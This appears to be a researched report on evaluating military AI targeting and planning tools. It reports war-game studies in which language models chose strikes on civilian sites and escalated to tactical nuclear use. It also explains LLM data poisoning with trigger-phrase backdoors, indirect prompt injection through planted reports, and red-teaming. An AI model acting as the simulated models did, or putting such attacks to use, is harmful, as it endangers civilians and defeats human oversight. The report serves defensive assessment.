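| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.77 |

An attack aimed at a purely civilian site is illegal, so any figure above zero in the second column is a serious finding. A run contained up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), and random choices from the menu would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. All three models therefore avoided most of the illegal options, but LLaMA-3.1 still chose one about every 73 actions. Only the difference in civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 is too large to be explained by chance. Moving the conflict between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made no detectable difference to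 the number of civilian strikes.

Strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful, but the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use and civilian target a score for expected civilian deaths, using the average of three past attacks. A bridge scored 5 and a hospital 210. The average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model with single questions would miss such a rise, so testers should also run sessions as long as those the staff will hold. The study does not show whether the models became more destructive because the sessions were long or because the war had become worse.

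Another method, which Drinkall attributes to Mavi and colleagues (2025), is to give a model openly unlawful orders and count how often it refuses. This test is simple to score, but it cannot detect a model that refuses an order to bomb a hospital and later chooses a hospital as a target from a list of options.

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, whose makers have also since released successors. He simulated 21 crises between two nuclear powers, each led by a model. Every pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.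 To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one.

Each model led a country 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Claude escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 12 of the 14, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear moves. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none of them did so in roughly 650 choices. The mildest move any model made was to return to the starting position.

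All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, and according to the paper's main text, both cases resulted from the accident rule, which escalated choices that were already at the nuclear level. In several footnotes, however, Payne describes GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war itself. Other researchers can check this against the results, which Payne has published. Claude never reached all-out war in its 14 games. Payne describes this as a red line, but 14 games are too few to establish one, because a model that started such a war in 19% of games would still have about a 5% chance of not starting one in 14.

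The most useful result for planners is that GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six positions without a deadline and in all eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, the probability of a split that extreme would be about 0.3%, although this calculation assumes the games were independent, and they were not entirely. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A tester could do so by running the same crisis with and without a deadline. Any headquarters that wants quick advice in an emergency should include this comparison, because a model that appears cautious in tests without a deadline may not be cautious when its prompt contains one.

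### How far simulations can be trusted

The prompts in these studies may have produced some of the aggression. As Drinkall acknowledges, a menu on which half the options are strikes may encourage strikes, and no competent staff would offer a commander a refugee camp as a target. Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, which makes it less surprising that Gemini wrote of unpredictability as a deliberate tactic. In at least one scenario, Payne told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, then counted reasoning about closing windows of opportunity as support for a theory of how rising powers behave. Every game also had a winner, which gave the models a reason not to concede.

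Artificial prompts are less of a problem for comparisons between models. Drinkall gave all three models the same menu of options, so the menu alone cannot explain why LLaMA-3.1 chose nearly four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5. A buyer can use the results to decide which model needs closer scrutiny, but not to predict how often either would recommend an illegal strike in a real headquarters. Testers could come closer to predicting this by removing the leader's personality from the prompt, offering fewer strikes and checking whether the same differences remain.

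A second objection is that nothing is at stake in a simulation, so a model may treat it as a game to win. People in war games do not face real consequences either. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery (2021) that abstract, computer-assisted war games are more likely to end in escalation because they hide the harm it does to people. A fair test therefore compares models with people who play the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues' study did. Drinkall's study had no human players, and Payne compared his models' use of nuclear weapons with the historical record, in which leaders faced real consequences.

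The simulations also leave out the planners, lawyers and commander who, in a headquarters, can all reject what a language model proposes. The models in these games acted as heads of state with nobody to overrule them. Payne's figures therefore do not estimate how often AI advice would lead to nuclear war. But if a model never proposes a concession, staff may not think of one either, even if they carefully check every option it lists. A planner can test for such omissions by counting how often the model's options include waiting, negotiating or gathering more information in scenarios where the experts listed these as acceptable.

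It is also uncertain whether the results apply to models retrained for military use. Drinkall considers it plausible that the same tendencies would persist, but only tests of the retrained models can show whether they do.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force tested planning software alongside military staff in three experiments in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Some news reports described software that outperformed people and others described software that made mistakes, largely because they covered different experiments.

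| | DASH 1 (April) | DASH 2 (July) | DASH 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Match weapons to targets | Build a full plan with supporting forces |
| Time without AI | Not published | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time with AI | One-seventh as long | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Number of options | Three times as many valid ones | 10, against 3 from people | Not published |
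| Workable options, people | Not published | Not published | 48% |
| Workable options, AI | Errors "on par" with people's | "On par"; one tool 70% | 97% for the best tool |

Henley (2025) gives the official account of DASH 1 in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Staff first worked through a combat scenario without the software and then a similar one with it. They made decisions seven times faster in the second scenario, but some of that improvement may have come from practice. Having half the teams start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

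The official release on DASH 2, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as people after two weeks of development. A few days later, Major General Claude said that the AI's options were not all completely viable and that the errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Both statements can be true, because people's options were not all viable either. The release also reports that 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid. It adds an untested projection that one adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%.

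The counts of options differ for a similar reason. Claude's figures are ten options against three, so the software's list is about 3.3 times as long. Breaking Defense divided the options by the time taken and calculated a rate 400 times as high. The release gives 30 times as many options, without specifying whether this is per problem or per hour. It also reports that two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute each, a person would need five hours to check the solutions to a single problem, so most of them could not help anyone who had to decide quickly.

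Henley's release, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's options were workable, compared with 48% of people's. It also describes the software as up to 90% faster, although cutting 19 minutes to less than one would save about 95%. Seven teams took part, and the release does not give the other teams' scores. The best of several scores tends to overstate how good the winner is. As an invented example, suppose 90% of each tool's options were workable and graders marked 30 from each. There would be a 76% chance that at least one of the seven tools got 29 or more right, or about 97%.

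In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, explained why the comparison was hard on people. The organisers deliberately gave them stressful problems outside their usual training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot under pressure but the best software did not. However, the company behind the winning tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that its software could read them. In a war, someone would have to redo this work whenever the data changed. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

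DASH 3 does not show that developers had fixed the weather errors from DASH 2 either. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects manually, for example by closing an airfield. That does not test whether software accounts for cloud blocking an infrared sensor. Ohlund also said that his team observed no hallucinations, but the release does not specify which tools used language models or how many statements were checked, so readers cannot use it to calculate an upper limit on the hallucination rate.

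Later experiments have added little public evidence on errors. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes a 2026 trial that combined tools from the first three events. One captain said his team completed five or six tasks with the software in the time one had taken without it. In the most recent event, described in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the rules of engagement changed during play. This is a good test of a planning tool, since a plan can become unlawful or unauthorised while staff are still reading it. Neither release reports what share of the options were workable. A planner considering one of these tools should ask the Air Force for that figure for every tool, the number of options graded and the worst errors, and should ask whether the graders knew which options came from software.

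## Cyberattack and deliberate deception

Error rates from a test measure accidental mistakes. An opponent can cause errors deliberately by choosing inputs unlike any in the test, and can make several errors happen together when they would do the most harm.

In the running example, the invented system misses 10% of military objects, an average of 10 a day. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing all of five particular launchers would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the opponent finds a type of cover that makes the model mistake a launcher for a farm shed, and covers all five launchers with it on the morning of an attack, the system misses them all. If the opponent does this on one day in 100, the average number of missed objects rises only to about 10.05 a day, so staff who watch the average won't notice.

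Further ordinary testing does not solve this, because the rule of three holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. An assessor therefore has to examine attacks separately, starting with what an opponent could change and what access they would need to do it.

### How NIST classifies attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classification of attacks on AI. It separates predictive AI, such as a vision model that labels buildings, from generative AI, such as a language model that writes summaries. For each type, it classifies attacks by when they happen, what the attacker wants and can control, and how much the attacker knows.

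An attacker may want to deny people timely and reliable service, which NIST calls an availability breakdown. An integrity violation makes the system produce wrong output that suits the attacker. A privacy compromise reveals training data or details of the model. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, which means getting around developers' limits on what a model will do. In targeting, integrity violations are usually the hardest to handle because the screen looks normal, whereas staff can see when a system has frozen.

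Poisoning is an attack on a model during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after training so that the model misclassifies it. A backdoor attack combines both, as the attacker uses poisoning to make the model react to a certain pattern, called a trigger, and later includes that pattern in an input.

An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from full ("white-box") to little or none ("black-box"). Few opponents will have full knowledge, but white-box tests are useful because they show the worst case.

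Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary hacking to other guides and do not advise on how much risk to accept. They warn that common machine-learning methods lack security proofs comparable to those in cryptography. Developers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. If a supplier describes a model as "robust", an assessor should ask which attacks the supplier tried.

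### From the supplier to the screen

The table follows the system from its training data to the analyst's screen. The examples are invented.

| Exposure | Effect on a decision | Possible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | The model mislabels any site that has a certain feature | Several errors share an odd detail | Trace the origin of the data and test altered copies of known cases |
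| Compromised supplier | An update changes which sites the system flags | Rankings shift although no new data arrived | Run a fixed set of known sites before each update |
| Altered database | A clinic disappears from the no-strike list | An entry changed with no report behind it | Compare the list with an offline copy |
| Physical decoy | A commander spends missiles on a dummy | The object gives off no heat and has left no tracks | Use a second type of sensor |
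| Misleading input | The model overlooks a launcher | The analyst and the model disagree about a clear image | Try covers and patterns on real vehicles |
| Hidden instructions in text | A summary leaves out a report of families | The summary gives advice that no source supports | Plant harmless instructions in test documents |
| Stolen model | None at first, but later deceptions work better | Unusual numbers of queries, or a missing laptop | Test against a team that has a full copy |
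| Intrusion or denial of service | Staff see false data, or none, when they must decide | Logins at odd hours, or frozen screens | Review the logs and practise without the system |

A closed network, one with no direct connection to the internet, protects against only some of these threats. It makes the model harder to query, steal or flood with traffic. It offers little protection against decoys, because the system is meant to collect images of the opponent's territory, where the opponent can place them. It also cannot remove a fault that was already in the software when it was installed.

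Suppliers are a growing source of risk because organisations increasingly build on models trained by others. The number of suppliers matters as well as their quality. If a platform had 60 suppliers, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious compromise in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one compromise would be about 45% (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Testing each update on known sites would catch a crude change but miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

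Databases need as much protection as models. If someone deletes a clinic from the no-strike list, a program that blocks strikes on listed sites will no longer protect it, even though the program itself is unchanged. Requiring two people with separate accounts to approve every deletion would help.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged the assumption in earlier research that an attacker had to control a certain share of a model's training data to poison it. Under that assumption, the attack seemed to become impractical as models grew, because larger models learn from more text. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the paper, with researchers from Oxford and ETH Zurich.

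The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how improbable the text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

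The attack worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Reaching 0.1%, the share in one earlier study, would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The team also tested fine-tuning, a later round of training that adapts a model to its job. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor. If a headquarters fine-tunes a commercial model on its own reports, adding more clean reports may not offset the effect of poisoned ones.

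The study does not show that 250 documents could make a model hide a missile site. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice, and more complex behaviour may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally apply after initial training, but in one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They tested only language models, so their numbers do not apply to a vision model that labels vehicles.

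How much of this applies to a closed military network depends on where the poisoned data enters. If the supplier trained the model on public web pages, the model could already be poisoned when it arrives. The opponent would still need to get the trigger to the model, but could put it in a document that the force is likely to collect, such as a public statement or an intercepted message. Poisoning the fine-tuning data would be harder, because the opponent would need access to classified files or to a contractor who prepares them. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of that route less. On a closed network, an opponent who cannot see the model's output also has to guess whether the trigger worked.

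Testers cannot try every possible trigger for a backdoor, but they can ask the supplier where the data came from and look for errors that have something in common. They can also limit the damage a backdoor could do, for instance by never letting a language model's summary replace the reports it is based on.

### Decoys and inputs that mislead a classifier

A convincing inflatable launcher fools both the vision model and the analyst who checks the image, which is a common-cause failure. A painted pattern that confuses only the model is easier to deal with if someone looks at the image. But if the pattern makes the model miss a vehicle, the model won't flag the image, and nobody may look at it.

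Decoys also use up the analyst's time. If the opponent in the running example sets out 50 dummies and the model flags 90% of them, the same rate as for real launchers, the analyst receives 45 more false flags. The total number of flags rises from 135 to 180, and precision falls from 67% to 50%. The measured false flag rate of 5% does not account for decoys, because the 900 ordinary sites in the test included nothing built to look like a launcher.

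Vassilev and colleagues cite civilian cases in which altered images made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes and made vision models mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. They write that attack methods have been demonstrated under real-world conditions and are steadily becoming more sophisticated. *SABER*, a programme description from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives a more cautious account of military use. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls a model's input can manipulate the model, but they usually test such attacks in simulations or in tidy physical settings. According to DARPA, nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, and the risks to AI on the battlefield remained "largely unknown".

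The two accounts are compatible, since a stop sign photographed from a few metres away is a much easier target for an attacker than a vehicle seen from orbit. Dust, shadow or a change of viewing angle may spoil a carefully designed pattern, but an opponent may not need such a pattern. In Shaya's radar experiments, a network identified many vehicles from the surrounding ground alone, which suggests that disturbing the ground might be enough to change the label the network assigns.

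Neither the civilian cases nor Shaya's results give an error rate for military images under attack. To get one, testers would have to put covers, patterns and dummies on real vehicles and photograph them with the sensors the force uses, from several angles and in different weather. They should also photograph the same vehicles without them, to separate the effect of the deception from that of the weather.

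A closed network gives little protection against deception, because the opponent attacks through the camera. The network does hide the model's answers, but an opponent who sees a missile hit a dummy knows that the dummy worked and can build more.

### Hidden instructions and stolen models

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, so it may follow an instruction that it finds in a document. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. In the running example, if one of the reports on a flagged site is a web page that the opponent wrote, it could contain an instruction to leave out any mention of families. If the model followed that instruction, the analyst would see a fluent summary that didn't mention them.

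Even a low success rate can be dangerous because the opponent can try many times. In an invented example where each planted document has a 1% chance of changing a summary and the attempts are independent, 200 documents give an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Testers can estimate the success rate by running each case with and without a harmless planted instruction and counting how often the summary changes. A low rate shows resistance only to the kinds of instruction they tried.

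Restricting a model's access and permissions can limit the harm from hidden instructions more dependably than filtering. A model that summarises outside documents should not be able to edit the target database, send messages or see files it does not need. Vassilev and colleagues list information leaks among the possible results of hidden instructions. A closed network with tight permissions leaves few ways for information to leak, but the model's summaries can still mislead the analyst.

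An opponent can also steal a model by copying its files, capturing a device, or sending the model many queries and learning from the answers (model extraction). Having a copy to practise on turns a black-box attacker into something close to a white-box one, although the theft itself does not change any recommendation. After a suspected theft, earlier tests that assumed an uninformed attacker no longer describe the risk.

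Vassilev and colleagues describe "energy-latency" attacks, which disrupt a model's service and require only the ability to query it. If such an attack delays an analysis by a few minutes, a commander with four minutes to decide may have to act without it.

### The Army's memo on its battlefield network

Ordinary security faults can matter more than any of these specialised attacks, as the US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) shows. The platform connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and includes AI services. The drone and software maker Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies.

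On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising a prototype battlefield communication system, wrote an internal memo about its security. The Reuters report *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) lists the memo's main findings. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system did not log what they did. It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

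Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

The figure of 200 counts vulnerabilities that require assessment, some of which may turn out to be harmless. The published parts of the memo do not report an actual intrusion. But without a log of users' actions, the Army would have struggled to show that nobody had misused the data. The missing log is arguably the worst of the faults for a targeting system, because staff could not trace who had opened or changed an entry.

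Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform", which may be true but does not address the faults in access control or in other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Reuters in early October that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. He said many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix. All three had a stake in the programme, and none of their replies included test results.

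Army officials gave more detail a year later, in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). By then, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. The officials said that each application undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the system, and that scanning continues while it is in use. Army Cyber Command had assessed the platform's defences during the past year's tests. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether the application had been compromised.

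The quarantine is the best evidence of improvement, because it shows a safeguard working in an exercise. But it is one event, and Axios does not report what the investigators found. The officials also said much more about scanning software than about who can see which data, which is the first problem in the memo.

Other official evidence suggests that the security testing was unfinished in early 2026. In an Army evaluation of a January–February exercise, cited in GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), evaluators left the system's vulnerabilities and its ability to survive new threats to be reviewed in future tests. DefenseScoop's *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (2026) reports that the Army was already giving the system to another large formation in September. An assessor would want to know whether the remaining tests took place before then.

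The Army also wants to approve software faster. In April, Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that the Army was close to adopting a continuous authority to operate, which lets developers release updates without new approval each time. Security fixes would reach soldiers sooner, but so would updates from a compromised supplier. Monitoring therefore has to work at least as fast as the updates.

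### SABER and what a red team can show

DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to build a red team for military AI. A red team is a group that attacks or misuses a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. SABER will test autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft, so its results will not apply directly to software that advises an analyst, although its method could still apply.

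According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the SABER programme was set up because researchers in most laboratory demonstrations control the data and can see inside the model, which an enemy usually cannot do. SABER is to run a series of realistic exercises over 24 months. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the full programme cannot finish before the middle of 2027.

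Two features of the design are worth copying. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the system, so that DARPA can compare levels of access. The team will also have to consider several sensors at once, such as a drone's colour and thermal cameras. This matters because a pattern that works against one camera may be plainly visible to the other.

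Suppose a red team defeats a targeting system in eight of ten attempts with a full copy of the model, but in only one of ten without it (invented figures). The system's safety then depends heavily on keeping the model secret. Its owner should guard the model files and have a plan in case someone steals them. If the team did equally well without a copy, guarding the files would not help much, and the owner would have to change the system or restrict its use.

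A single successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists under the conditions of the exercise. The team can also record how much time and access it needed, whether the defenders noticed, and whether the false output reached the commander. Failed attacks prove much less, because red-team attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy might do. Ten failures therefore cannot be used to calculate an upper limit on the enemy's chance of success. The enemy may have more people, more time to prepare, and an idea the team did not think of.

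An exercise also covers only one version of the software. Automated tools make it easier to repeat the simpler attacks after every update. The U.S. Army's *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (2026) describes one such platform, ARGUS, which the Army built to stress-test AI models. These tools repeat known attacks, which frees human attackers to look for new ones.

### Scoring a threat

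One simple way to decide which possible attacks to deal with first is to score each one from 1 to 3 on four questions, with 3 the worst for the defender. How easily could the opponent get the necessary access? How little skill would the attack take? How bad would the effect be, where 1 is a delay, 2 is a wasted strike and 3 is deaths? How likely is the attack to go unnoticed until it is too late? The scores below are invented.

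| Threat | Access | Skill | Effect | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy launcher in a field | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction in a collected report | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Clinic deleted from the no-strike list | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Backdoor in the vision model | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Flood of traffic that slows the system | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

It is better to assess the threats by their effect first. Every threat that scores 3 for effect needs a safeguard that would still work if the attack succeeded, such as an offline copy of the no-strike list. The access and skill scores then help to decide which safeguard to build first. Adding up the three scores would be a mistake, because they are only ranks and an easy attack does not make up for a mild effect. The first three threats would each total 10, although the dummy launcher wastes a missile and the deleted entry could kill a ward full of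 patients.

Access and skill are also the scores most likely to change during a war. A lost laptop or a captured contractor can suddenly raise an access score. On a platform like the September 2025 prototype, where any authorised user could reach all the data, the deleted clinic would no longer score 1 for access. The skill an attack requires falls as AI models get better at finding and exploiting faults in software. The UK AI Security Institute measures how well new models do this, and its latest results are a reason to revise the skill scores even if nothing in the headquarters has changed.

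The score for how often staff notice attacks should allow for repeated attempts. If staff notice 90% of attacks of some kind, an opponent who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one past them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The opponent may stop once staff recognise an attack, but can keep trying if staff record a strange label as another of the model's ordinary mistakes.

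## How well people catch the system's errors

An assessor can measure the error rates of human review, as with any other component of the system. In the running example, the invented system sends the analyst 135 flags a day, 90 right and 45 wrong. The table gives daily averages for four imaginary analysts.

| The analyst | Correct flags passed on | False flags passed on | Precision after review |
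|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Rejects half the flags at random | 45 | 22.5 | 67% |
| Rejects 80% of false flags and 10% of correct ones | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Rejects 95% of false flags and 50% of correct ones | 45 | 2.25 | 95% |

A high rejection rate does not prove that an analyst reviews flags well. The analyst who rejects flags at random keeps half of them from the commander, but a third of those that get through are still wrong. The most cautious analyst stops nearly all the false flags but also discards half of the launchers that the system found. An assessor can't tell these analysts apart by counting approvals, and needs to know what share of the wrong flags and what share of the right flags each one rejects.

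### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or missing something because the system gave no alert. Psychologists call the first an error of commission, such as when an analyst approves a grain store as a target because the screen labels it a missile store. They call the second an error of omission, such as when an analyst never examines a launcher because the model left it unmarked. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a system's correct advice.

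Reducing one of these errors may not reduce the others. If a commander warns staff that the software is unreliable, they will probably reject more flags, both false and correct, so they will make fewer errors of commission but discard more real launchers. Training staff to read images better could reduce both errors. Neither the warning nor the training reduces errors of omission if nobody looks at the 865 sites without a flag.

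### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested how future officers respond to wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point judged whether pictures of aircraft showed friendly or enemy planes. They were 45% of the 529 cadets invited from an international relations course that every cadet has to take. The comparison group came from an identical experiment on the general public in 2022 and consisted of the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

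Participants learned to distinguish the planes by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each whether they were right. Then they identified ten more, with either ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, they received advice after their first answer and could keep or change it. In the rest, they got no advice and their first answer was final. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and whether it was right. They also varied whether participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

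The last five pictures were harder, and some hid one of the three features completely, so participants could not always check the AI's advice. The researchers therefore measured automation bias and algorithm aversion only in trials with AI advice on the five easier pictures.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
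| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice (95% interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) |

The rates of 9.0% for the public and 3.9% for cadets understate the problem, because they are shares of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right. If half the advice was wrong, as the random assignment implies, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 trials (8%) and the public in 143 of about 796 (18%). The adjusted estimates are almost the same; they use only the 870 trials with wrong advice and allow for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge and opinions of AI. An assessor should use the adjusted estimates, because they measure how often people follow wrong advice, which is what matters in practice.

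If analysts in the running example followed wrong advice as often as the cadets did, they would pass on about four of the 45 false flags a day, or about eight at the public's rate. The earlier hazard analysis assumed that an analyst stops 99% of false flags, which would let through about one every two days. Experienced analysts may do much better than cadets, but a planner needs evidence to assume 99%.

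Even the adjusted figures include trials in which the participant's first answer was wrong, so wrong advice could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Cadets identified 77% of the practice pictures correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If first answers in the test were about as accurate, wrong advice led cadets to abandon a right answer roughly one time in ten and the public about one time in three. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's deference may have been sensible. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers had allowed for the difference between the two groups.

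The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is less trustworthy. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, so they seem to have counted anyone who was right from the start and kept their answer as rejecting correct advice. Only someone whose first answer was wrong can really reject correct advice. If half the advice was right, 229 rejections would be 89% of the cadets' trials with correct advice, and people who got 77% right in practice are unlikely to have been wrong that often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. Their results are therefore weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse to AI, or that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

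Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the note described extensive testing and in 4.6% when it said testing was still under way. For the public, the note made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). The overall share of changed answers is about twice as high for both groups in the paper's summary tables, so the ratios are more reliable than the levels. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust, but the note gave no information about accuracy in this experiment, because the researchers had randomised which advice was right. A supplier's false claim about testing might therefore sway such cadets as easily as a true one.

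The experiment has other limits. Cadets are students, and their only reward was a bonus worth 0.1% of the course points. Recognising a plane from three features is much simpler than judging from several reports whether a building is military. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using Maven sees the model's mark on the image from the start. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

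The gap between 2022 and 2025 matters because people became much more familiar with AI in those years. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person is still a beginner with AI. They could test this by repeating the experiment with a new public sample. They also suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower error rate, but say they cannot prove it. Their measure of AI knowledge and experience did not predict who followed wrong advice. The lower error rate could still be due to military training, the academy's selection of applicants, or the cadets' greater motivation to do well.

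### The study of 9,000 people

The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, using the same aircraft task. They expected reliance on AI to rise and then level off as people learned more about it, and the results roughly matched. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little more tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most.

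This pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make staff worse at reviewing, by giving them confidence before they have learned how the software fails. The study cannot establish this, because it compared different people at one time instead of following the same people through a course. It probably also included few experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

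### Studies with serving personnel

Serving officers' opinions of AI are better documented than their ability to catch its mistakes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust imaginary AI systems in a large war. Each officer rated nine combinations of features such as precision, purpose and degree of human control. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous, and 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths.

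These officers did not trust AI unconditionally. But they knew from the survey how precise each system was, which someone reviewing a single flag does not know. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent" for strike systems that have no human to hold accountable. A supplier's figure cannot guarantee that, because precision also depends on how common military sites are in the area. Lushenko also notes that the survey did not reproduce the sleep loss and anxiety of a real crisis.

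An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to an actual decision. Researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the input came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when many civilians were likely to die, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

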